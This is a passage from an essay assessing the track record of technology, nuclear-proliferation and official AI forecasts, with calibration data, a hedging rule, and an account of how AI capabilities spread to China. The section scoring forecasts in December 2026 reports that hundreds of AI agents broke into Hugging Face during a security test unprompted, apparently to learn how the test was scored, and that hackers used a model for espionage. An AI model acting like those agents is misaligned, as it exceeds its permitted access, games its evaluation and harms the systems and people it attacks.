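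Other studies of technology forecasts give much lower scores, largely because they define success more strictly. One counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened close to the predicted year, and found that just 14 percent of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead were correct. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined 40 "breakthroughs" chosen by MIT's Technology Review and found that only four had reached $10 billion in sales. A forecast that a technology will exist by 2020 is far easier to get right, because the technology can arrive at any time in the preceding twenty years.

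### False alarms about nuclear weapons

Governments have also repeatedly expected weapons that did not appear. The United States overestimated Soviet missile numbers in the 1950s, and the Rumsfeld Commission's five-year missile timelines arguably proved too short. The most harmful error was probably the judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which helped to justify a war.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery compared American intelligence on 16 countries suspected of seeking nuclear weapons with what those countries had achieved. The United States had overestimated nine of them, as Koch reports in *Weapons grade*. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on the same subject, describes how the United States overestimated some countries' progress and underestimated that of others. Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) surveyed forecasts since the start of the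 Cold War and found that nuclear weapons had consistently spread more slowly than most experts expected. Independent experts exaggerated the pace more than the intelligence agencies did.

Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He compared American, British and German intelligence on nuclear programmes during the Cold War and calculated that the American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time. He also found that the agencies' underestimates had been ten times as common as their overestimates since the 1960s.

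Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each researcher counted. Montgomery started with countries suspected of wanting the bomb and gave each one a single verdict. Bollfrass counted estimates, so a country that the agencies judged correctly many times adds many successes. Miller's results suggest that the period matters too, since the agencies raised most of their false alarms in 1957 and 1958. These differences don't fully explain a ratio of ten to one, and the evidence doesn't settle whether intelligence more often exaggerates or underestimates.

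The verdicts can also change. In 2010 Montgomery cited North Korea as an example of exaggeration, because he doubted American warnings that it was enriching uranium in centrifuges. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges. The warnings may still have been overstated when officials first gave them, but the case had become a much weaker example of exaggeration.

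Montgomery thinks American policy distorted the intelligence. Warnings about North Korea grew more alarming as relations with it deteriorated. He also argues that foreign help is often worth less than it seems, because the parts that countries buy secretly tend to be bad. Libya and Iraq both had a lot of help but failed to build a bomb. Yusuf, by contrast, considers outside assistance a major factor in the long-term spread of nuclear weapons. Both can be right, since the value of help depends on how well a country can use it. Bollfrass found that agencies were typically less accurate about programmes that relied heavily on imports. An analyst therefore has to assess both what a country has bought and what its engineers can do with it.

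Some warnings become false alarms because governments act on them. If the United States hears that an ally may want the bomb and persuades it not to build one, the forecast is wrong but the warning was useful. American opposition helped keep West Germany from building a bomb. An audit that compares forecasts with outcomes will still count such a warning as an error, unless the forecaster said what would happen if Washington did nothing.

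### When officials say "10 percent"

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman directly tested the calibration of 1,894 military officers and civilian national security officials at four military colleges. They came from more than forty countries, mostly NATO members and partners. Each person estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Together they made 63,130 estimates.

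Statements the officials rated 10 percent likely to be true were true 32 percent of the time, and those they rated 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time. Even when they answered 0 or 100 percent, claiming complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent to everything. The statements they rated likelier were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

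The officials also tended to overestimate the chance of whatever they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the two average answers added up to 110 percent, when they should have added up to about 100. The wording of a question can therefore change a forecast. Analysts may think a country is more likely to have a missile by 2035 if they are asked whether it will have one than if they are asked whether it will still lack one.

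Friedman reduced overconfidence by having a random group first read about the overconfidence of earlier participants, which took about two minutes. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not read it (lower is better), almost entirely because they gave less extreme answers. They still did worse than people answering 50 percent throughout. Friedman surveyed everyone only once, so he could not tell whether the effect lasted. In ordinary calibration training, which takes longer, people make estimates, see how they did and try again. He also cites two trials in which other training improved accuracy, one using a set of six videos for intelligence analysts and the other a one-hour online course for amateur forecasters.

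These were survey answers, not official estimates. The officials worked alone, without looking anything up, and most of the statements were about present facts. Overconfidence was even greater on the roughly 2,500 answers that were forecasts, though those questions may have been harder. Official estimates involve research and review by colleagues and managers. That process seems to have produced underconfidence in Canada, but the NIEs of 1957 and 1958 also went through it, and only six of the 14 events their drafters treated as certain happened.

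The 32 percent figure also depends on how many of the survey's statements were true. If half were, the odds of being true for statements the officials marked "10 percent" were a little under half the odds for the survey as a whole. If the same people had judged equally well on a set where only one statement in ten was true, about 5 percent of the statements they marked "10 percent" would have been true. New weapons rarely appear within a given period, so an agency's "10 percent" may deserve more trust than the survey suggests.

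Friedman advises officials who think something is unlikely to consider a chance nearer 40 percent than 10. That is good advice for the people he surveyed, but it would have made the Canadian forecasts much worse. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that telling all analysts to beware of overconfidence may make them underconfident, and that an agency has to know the direction of its errors before it tries to correct them.

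### When to act on a small chance

A government can prepare for an event it does not expect. Preparing makes sense if

p × L > C

where p is the probability of the event, L is the loss that the preparation would prevent, and C is its cost. Without the hedge, the government should expect to lose p × L on average. With it, the government pays C for certain. The break-even probability is C divided by L.

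Suppose the avoidable loss is 100 and the hedge costs 15, so the break-even probability is 15 percent. An adviser puts the chance of the event at 10 percent. Whether the government should hedge depends on how well calibrated the adviser is.

| What the adviser's "10 percent" means in practice | Expected loss without the hedge | Buy the hedge for 15? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent, if perfectly calibrated | 10 | No |
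| 32 percent, as in Friedman's survey | 32 | Yes |
| About 1 percent, as in the Canadian reports | 1 | No |

A planner who does not know whether his adviser is overconfident or timid can average the two cases. If he thinks the survey and the Canadian reports are equally good guides, the probability is 16.5 percent and the hedge is just worth buying. The risk that the adviser is overconfident outweighs the chance that he is timid, because a stated 10 percent can be too low by much more than it can be too high.

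L covers only the loss that the hedge would prevent. If a missile defence would stop half of a loss of 100, L is 50 and the break-even probability doubles to 30 percent. The rule also assumes that a loss of 100 is exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 10. A government facing a loss it could not recover from may reasonably pay more for a hedge, as people do when they insure their houses.

C, the cost of the hedge, can be larger than the price of the equipment, because it should also include the effect of any weapons a rival builds in response. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, hardly any of the Cold War analysts who leaned towards the worst case considered that Soviet programmes might partly be a reaction to American ones.

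The rule works only if the forecaster leaves the hedging to the planner. Suppose the true chance is 10 percent and an analyst, wanting to be safe, reports 20. The planner multiplies 20 percent by 100 and gets 20. Because he can't tell that the analyst added a safety margin, he pays 15 for protection worth 10.

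## Official forecasts of AI since 2016

In 2016 the White House held five public workshops on AI and collected 161 written comments. That October it published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. The council forecast that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades", described this as the consensus of private-sector experts and said its own technology committee agreed.

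John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer, signed the cover letter, dated 12 October 2016. They thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed human intelligence across the board in the next 20 years, or by October 2036. On the intelligence agencies' official scale, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent, although the White House didn't have to use that scale. The council's "will not" allows no chance of error, so if "decades" means at least two, the council was making a bolder claim about the same period.

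The council defined general AI as a future system whose apparently intelligent behaviour is "at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks". This test is demanding, because the forecast cannot be proved wrong while people are still better at even one kind of mental work. The council did not say whether "a person" meant an ordinary adult or a specialist in each field.

### How the council got to "decades"

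Besides citing experts, the council made a technical argument. AI in 2016 consisted of programs for particular tasks, such as playing Go or labelling photographs, and each task needed its own methods. Researchers had tried for decades to broaden such programs into general ones and had made "little headway". The council also pointed to a long history of premature predictions. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

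The council cited a survey that fitted its forecast badly. In that 2014 survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, half of the AI researchers thought general AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. Someone who believed that could hardly think it very unlikely by 2036. If "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 20 percent, the probability would have to rise by at least 30 percentage points in the last four years.

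The council fairly called the survey's predictions highly uncertain. Only 170 of the 549 people invited had replied, many of them had attended conferences on general AI, and the most-cited researchers in the sample gave a later date, 2050. But uncertainty is a reason to give a wider range of dates, and the council wrote "will not" without qualification. It also cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. That finding was as good a reason to distrust the council's forecast as to distrust a promise of general AI by 2036.

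The council concluded that long-term concerns about super-intelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified, which would mean that when such AI arrived hardly mattered to current policy. Those policies were to deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety and to pay for some research on the longer term.

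This argument is right that research on making AI systems reliable is useful whether general AI is ten years away or fifty, but the date affects how much a government should spend and how soon it should have inspectors who can test a dangerous model. Few people objected at the time. MIRI, a research institute that had warned about advanced AI for years, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* because the council had at least recommended research on long-term risks.

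### JASON: a revolution in AI, but not in general AI

Three months later the Pentagon got a similar answer from JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes how neural networks, a decades-old technique, had suddenly started to work around 2010. Researchers now had chips fast enough to train much larger networks, and huge collections of labelled examples to train them on. But JASON saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution" in general AI. The Pentagon had asked whether researchers had made the breakthroughs needed for machines to acquire knowledge in a general way, and JASON answered, "Generally speaking, no." It advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on general AI modest.

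Most of JASON's advice describes AI in 2017 and gives no dates, but a department deciding what research to fund has to read such advice as a forecast. JASON's one forward-looking claim was that the recent breakthroughs "may impact AGI [artificial general intelligence] only modestly".

JASON's key assumption was that neural networks needed large sets of examples that people had labelled, such as photographs marked "cat", and that a network trained on one set learned one job. JASON knew that some methods could do without labels, but only "in special cases".

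One of those special cases became the main route. A language model learns by predicting the next word of ordinary text, and since the text itself contains the answer, nobody has to label it. Training on much of the internet then gives one network some knowledge of almost everything people write about, including how to translate, program and solve mathematical problems. Google researchers published the design that made this practical, the transformer, in June 2017, five months after JASON's report. It is built around a mechanism called attention, which weighs how much each word matters to the others. JASON had also discussed attention, as a way for image-recognition programs to save computation by skipping parts of an image such as empty sky.

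ALPAC and Lighthill were wrong about the long term because a different method replaced the one they examined, whereas JASON examined the right method but underestimated how far it would go. JASON's scientists explained how more computing power and data had made an old technique successful, yet their advice gave little weight to the possibility that further increases would bring similar gains.

The report's summary was too optimistic about self-driving cars. It listed them among the successes of neural networks and described them as "limited less by technology than by policy". A later chapter was more cautious, saying that performance was only becoming acceptable in benign environments and that military ground vehicles would take at least a decade of hard work. Nearly ten years later, driverless taxis run in a limited number of cities, so the later chapter was more accurate.

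### From "little to no progress" to "almost certain"

In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence reported in *AI in the UK* that there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI. It cited one source for this, written evidence from Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, and gave no date for when general AI might arrive. The committee thought many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and warned that the excitement was unlikely to last indefinitely.

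The US National Intelligence Council's 2021 outlook for the next two decades was vaguer still. ODNI's *Structural Forces*, the chapter on technology, describes general AI as a system that "in the future may match or exceed" human understanding and learning. Because of the word "may", nothing that happens by 2040 could prove this wrong. The council did make specific predictions about AI's ordinary uses, for example that AI would transform almost all industries.

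The House of Lords returned to the subject after ChatGPT's release, and this time a committee gave dates and degrees of confidence. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) judged it "almost certain" that existential risks, meaning global threats to human life, would not materialise within three years, and "highly likely" that they would not within ten. The committee also judged a catastrophe "not likely" within three years but would not rule it out.

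These forecasts are better than a flat "will not", but the probabilities they imply are alarming. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means about 80 to 90 percent, which leaves a 10 to 20 percent chance of an existential threat materialising by early 2034. In the same paragraph, the committee called the likelihood a "remote chance", which on that scale means 5 percent at most. It also called concerns about such a threat exaggerated. The members may not have had the scale in mind, but if they did, they thought there might be a one-in-ten chance of a threat to all human life within a decade.

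The catastrophe forecast has a different problem, which is that the committee defines a catastrophe inconsistently. Its summary requires both more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions in damage, whereas its chapter on risk says deaths, casualties "and/or" damage above £10 billion. A cyberattack that cost £15 billion and killed nobody would count only under the chapter's definition.

Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* records Lord Strasburger's complaint in a later debate that three years was not very reassuring for people "who hope to live longer than three years". He left out the ten-year judgment, but his concern had some basis in the evidence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had told the committee that language models still lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans. The committee's confidence about the next decade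 depended on researchers being slow to fix this, but Russell could not say with any certainty that they would need more than 20 years.

Wooldridge, whose evidence supported the 2018 statement, was also the 2024 committee's specialist adviser. This was not improper, but it means the two reports are not fully independent. If governments and parliaments keep consulting the same small group of experts, their forecasts can agree and all be wrong.

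### The score in December 2026

Only half of the 20 years covered by the White House forecast have passed, so it is too early to judge the forecast as a whole. Some of the narrower claims are easier to judge.

| Claim | Made by | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General AI is at least decades away | National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | Open until 2036, and depends on the definition |
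| General AI is very unlikely within 20 years | Holdren and Smith, 2016 | Open, but looks too confident |
| Widening narrow AI makes little headway towards general AI | National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | True of the past, but failed as a guide to the future |
| Machines will outdo people at more and more tasks | Holdren and Smith, 2016 | Right |
| Recent breakthroughs may affect general AI only modestly | JASON, 2017 | Failed |
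| Only large organisations will be able to do much of the leading research | JASON, 2017 | Right |
| Little to no progress towards general AI | House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2018 | Defensible then, out of date within a few years |
| General AI may come | ODNI, 2021 | Cannot fail |
| AI is unlikely to automate hacking fully by 2025 | British government, 2023 | Held, but not for long |
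| No AI catastrophe is likely by February 2027 | House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, 2024 | Holding, with two months left |

The hacking forecast was right for the period it covered but became a poor guide about seven months later. In the autumn of 2025, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign. People still made a few key decisions, so the campaign was not fully automated. But in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, without anyone directing them to. An investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

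Whether general AI has already arrived is disputed. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it had when the company launched its GPT-6 Astra model in 2026, according to Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers. His claim had some basis. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It also scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests players in unfamiliar puzzle worlds without instructions, and used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 percent of the levels. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

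In the same month, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2, the best, averaged 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble telling which findings mattered.

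These results can both be true because they measure different abilities. A proof has a definite goal, and a computer can check every step. Nobody can check in the same way whether a research report has picked out the right finding, so a model gets much less practice with clear feedback on that kind of work.

General AI has not arrived under the White House definition if "a person" means a competent professional, because Epoch's employees still do some cognitive tasks better than AI. If it means an ordinary adult, the answer is much less clear, because most adults would fail Epoch's tests too. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 72.6 percent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer work, but that score is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. JASON's definition is stricter in one place, where it covers any task a human might do, including housework and plumbing.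 Elsewhere, JASON limits it to intellectual tasks.

A fairer test of the 2016 forecast may be the warning signs that the council itself collected. It had asked researchers how officials would recognise that general AI was getting closer, and they suggested three kinds of milestone:

- a system that handles broad, loosely defined work, such as a robot that does all the routine housecleaning as well as a person;
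- a single method that replaces several separate ones;
- a model that can transfer what it has learned, for example from translating English into Spanish to writing poetry in Russian.

Language models had passed the transfer milestone by 2023 at the latest. They had also largely passed the single-method milestone, since transformers now handle text, images, sound and computer code. No robot is publicly known to have passed the housecleaning milestone. The researchers disagreed about which path led to general AI, so passing two of the three milestones does not mean that two-thirds of the work is done. But they had told the government to watch for these signs, and two appeared within seven years of a forecast of "at least decades".

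Suppose, by contrast, that someone had learned nothing since 2016 except that general AI had not yet arrived. If she had started with a 10 percent chance spread evenly over 20 years, 5 of those percentage points would have covered the decade now past, and the chance for the remaining decade would be 5/95, or about 5 percent. If she had started with 20 percent, the top of the "very unlikely" range, the chance would now be about 11 percent. Both figures look much too low, given that people already seriously argue about whether the technology has met the definition.

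### Did anyone else do better?

The council's forecast matched that of the AI profession. MIRI collected excerpts from comments sent to the White House in 2016. In one, Stephen Smith of AAAI, the main American AI society, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligent AI, and that successes such as AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten a Go champion, gave people a false impression of general ability. Another professional group told the White House that most experts thought broad superhuman intelligence was "decades away and might never be realized". Obama spoke to *Wired* magazine of "three decades, five decades", and expected that future generations would "be able to see it coming".

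A panel of prominent researchers convened by Stanford University was even more definite in September 2016. JASON quotes its conclusion that nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future. Ten years later, companies sell agents that pursue a goal for hours or days. A user normally sets the goal, so the panel could still defend its wording. That defence is harder for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, which nobody had asked them to do.

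Researchers who gave numerical forecasts were less inclined to rule out rapid progress. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 of them in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Their combined forecast was a 10 percent chance within 9 years, and a 50 percent chance within 45, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. A straight line between those points gives about 22 percent by 2036, which is above the top of the "very unlikely" range, even though the survey described a harder achievement than the council had.

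The survey's forecasts were not very accurate either. When Grace's team asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, respondents put the date for a 50 percent chance more than 70 years later, although the two questions describe nearly the same thing. The researchers surveyed expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but it could do so about three years earlier. They expected it to take about four decades for AI to routinely prove theorems worth publishing in leading mathematics journals. When the survey was repeated in 2023, respondents gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at everything by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

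Experts in and out of government underestimated how quickly one method would spread from task to task, but officials also made the forecasts sound more certain. The researchers' flawed answers implied perhaps a one-in-five chance by 2036, which officials turned into "very unlikely" in a cover letter and "will not" in the report behind it. The 1995 missile estimate omitted its drafters' doubts in the same way, by leaving out the probabilities they had worked out for each country.

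Some individuals gave much earlier dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wrote in 2011 that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2028, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had long predicted 2029. They may turn out to be nearly right, but it is easy in hindsight to find people who named an early date. Simon had named one too, and a government in 2016 had no obvious way to know that Legg was a better guide. It could have given Legg's view some weight, as the council almost did in a footnote that put the range of expert opinion at "2030 to centuries from now".

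### Scenarios instead of forecasts

Official bodies now rarely say that general AI will not come by some date. They describe several possible futures instead.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, comes closest to a joint official view. More than 100 experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. They considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. In the same month, the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, set out four paths to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Britain's Government Office for Science had already developed five scenarios for 2030, ranging from AI that disappoints to highly capable systems that people struggle to control.

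| Outlook | Probabilities | Date | Assumptions | Alternative futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House council, 2016 | One, in words, in the cover letter | 2036 | Stated in part | No faster path worked out |
| House of Lords committee, 2024 | In words | 2027 and 2034 | Stated in part | None worked out |
| British government scenarios | None | 2030 | Stated | Five |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | None for the main paths | 2030 | Stated | Three |
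| OECD, 2026 | None | 2030 | Stated | Four |

By the GAO's standards, the recent outlooks are much better at stating assumptions and considering alternatives. The international experts, for example, wrote that progress could slow if data or energy ran short, and could accelerate if AI systems sped up AI research. Officials can watch for these conditions, whereas the earlier forecast of "at least decades" named none.

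The drawback is that these outlooks can hardly be wrong, since they list stalled, continued and accelerated progress as possibilities, which covers every outcome. Sherman Kent thought such lists useless to a planner. Suppose a government should prepare for an acceleration if its chance is at least 15 percent. Calling an acceleration "plausible" does not help the government decide, since that could mean 5 percent or 40 percent. The experts could solve this by giving each path a rough probability, and they could add a warning about how little they trust those numbers.

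Outlooks can also lag behind events. In the House of Lords in February 2026, Lord Ranger said that most experts expected general AI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He was speaking for himself, not the government. His dates are close to those in the 2023 survey, which researchers answered before the first AI agents could do much useful work. A few days earlier, another peer had quoted a December 2025 warning from the government's AI Security Institute that AI might in the worst case cause a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The quoted passage gives neither a probability nor a date, so the two statements do not strictly conflict, but a minister who heard both could not have judged from them how serious the risk was.

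### A pace that outsiders cannot see

The simplest way to forecast AI, assuming it will keep improving at its recent measured rate, can go badly wrong. METR published evidence of this in November 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used the company's internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

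A doubled pace matters more than it may seem because AI progress tends to compound. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every six months, it grows by a factor of 16 in two years. If the pace then doubles, so that each doubling takes three months, the length grows by a factor of 256 in two years. A forecaster who assumed the old pace would expect that growth to take four years. The forecast would be two years too late even if the pace never rose again, and the pace will rise again if better models keep speeding up research.

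This is also a problem for the scenario in which progress "continues at its current rate", which experts described in February 2026 using data from 2025 and earlier. If the rate has since doubled at a leading company, a reader who chooses it as the moderate scenario may be choosing a slow one.

METR's finding covers only one company and tasks with clear goals, whereas Epoch's models did worst on tasks that required judging what was important. The speed-up could also fade if researchers run short of chips for their experiments, even if AI gives them plenty of ideas. Forecasters of Soviet missiles erred both by projecting growth that had not happened and by assuming that real growth would soon stop, so projecting the doubled rate for ten years is no safer than projecting the old one. The finding does mean that forecasters cannot treat the average pace of 2024 and 2025 as a law.

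Outsiders will find it hard to do better because they cannot see the best evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but it leaves the public with METR's conclusion and without most of the data behind it. Projections from published results therefore omit the most important evidence.

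Anthropic's own account was not an adequate substitute. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about their use of its models. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse questions, and noted that people answer such questions inaccurately. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by 19 percent. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automated it. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's next risk report, from August, had understated the acceleration of research.

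Much of the other evidence was also private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. An official forecaster who read only the public version would have had to rely on the company's account of the results.

In 2016 most basic research on AI came from universities and from companies that regularly published their findings. The White House council warned that year that if competition made the companies more secretive, "monitoring of progress may become more difficult". It recommended that industry keep the government informed, including about whether any milestone was likely soon. American officials can find out how fast AI is improving far more easily than the CIA could find out about Soviet reactors in 1948, when it was guessing from shipments of calcium. This is because most of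 the leading companies are in the United States, and Congress could require them to show officials what Anthropic showed METR.

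## Forecasting who will obtain an AI capability

The White House council and JASON were judging when general AI might first exist anywhere. Governments also need to know when a particular country, company or criminal group will obtain a capability that someone else already has. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders. By September the Chinese company Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic and found that it could also build complete exploits (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

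A group obtains a capability on the earliest of several dates:

date obtained = min(date built alone, date of first existence + delay of the fastest acquisition route)

Suppose a hacking group would need ten years to train a model like Mythos Preview by itself. An analyst could estimate this correctly from the group's engineers and budget and still be more than nine years off about when the group will have such a model, because it could download GLM-5.3 after about five months. Ignoring what can be acquired from others does much less harm to a forecast of when a capability will first exist. The first developer buys chips and reads other people's research, but it has no finished model to copy.

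### What each route provides

| Route | What the recipient gets | What it still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading an open-weight model | A complete model | Computing power to run it, integration, later improvements |
| Distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) | Some of the other model's abilities | A good model of its own, computing power for training |
| Buying or smuggling chips | Computing power | Data centres, electricity, engineers, a model |
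| Renting computing power abroad | The use of chips for as long as their owner allows | Data, engineers, a model |
| Hiring staff | Know-how, including what nobody writes down | Money, equipment, time |
| Reading published research | Methods | Engineering, data, computing power, the unpublished details |
| Stealing weights | A complete model that its developer kept private | The same as for a download, without the developer's help |

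American companies download Chinese models on a large scale. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China reported that firms from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies were adopting them because they were cheap, adaptable and competitive with leading American systems. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Sales figures would not have shown that Airbnb and DoorDash used Chinese models, because neither had paid a Chinese developer anything. Bitterfeld's calcium was easier to trace because it left railway papers that Western intelligence could find.

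The chairmen also wrote that Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models, and that much of China's apparent progress depends on this copying. The published evidence of copying does not show how much progress these developers would have made without it.

Distillation may also leave gaps in a model's abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this explains the weaknesses of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. Two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the model together. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code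 on the target, in 41 tasks. The best American models achieved it in 20 of them on average. American companies block many requests for exploits, so a developer who copied their models' answers would see few examples. But Moonshot may instead have had less computing power to train its model on such tasks.

Chinese companies buy many of their chips legally. Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, shipped about 2.2 million AI cards in China in 2025, or 55 percent of the market, according to the research firm IDC, cited in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks*. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that in January 2026 lawmakers of both parties criticised the administration for allowing sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China. Smuggling also continued, and a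 House committee added a Justice Department press release on H200 smuggling to its hearing record, according to Citizen Portal. Some members of Congress want advanced chips to report their location, according to a transcript from U.S. Congress (2025).

A company can also take its data to chips in another country. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives to train AI models on rented servers containing Nvidia chips. American controls mainly restrict where chips go, so they are less effective against customers who use the chips remotely.

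Hiring has helped China's main memory chip maker, CXMT, catch up quickly. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that CXMT poached engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and that American and Japanese equipment suppliers taught it parts of the manufacturing process. CXMT still needed government money and large stocks of foreign machinery.

Published research spreads methods from followers as well as leaders. OpenAI kept secret how it trained o1, a model released in September 2024 that reasons at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its training method in a paper, and researchers elsewhere reproduced parts of the method within weeks.

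The quickest way to get a model that its developer keeps private would be to steal its weights. A model's weights can fit on a pocket-sized drive; those of DeepSeek's V3 take up about 700 gigabytes. The best-known recent prosecution, however, was for stealing know-how. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's trade secrets. They covered its AI chips and the software that runs them in large clusters, so a thief would still have to build the machines.

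### Measuring how far behind China is

Forecasters usually express China's position as a lag in months. CAISI calculates it by treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI estimates the abilities from all the results together, then looks for the date when American models reached the Chinese model's level.

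CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model lagged by eight months, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of two months.

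The choice of tests explains most of the difference. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks it reported, whereas CAISI committed to a set in advance and included tests that developers could not have seen. On one of these unseen tests, which requires rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent. On a widely used public test of software engineering, the gap was only 5 points.

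Other evaluations have found shorter lags. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares an earlier Zhipu model with American models, overall and in cyberattacks alone. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a lag in cyber skills of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and found that it had since narrowed. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's own index.

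| Chinese model | Tester | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

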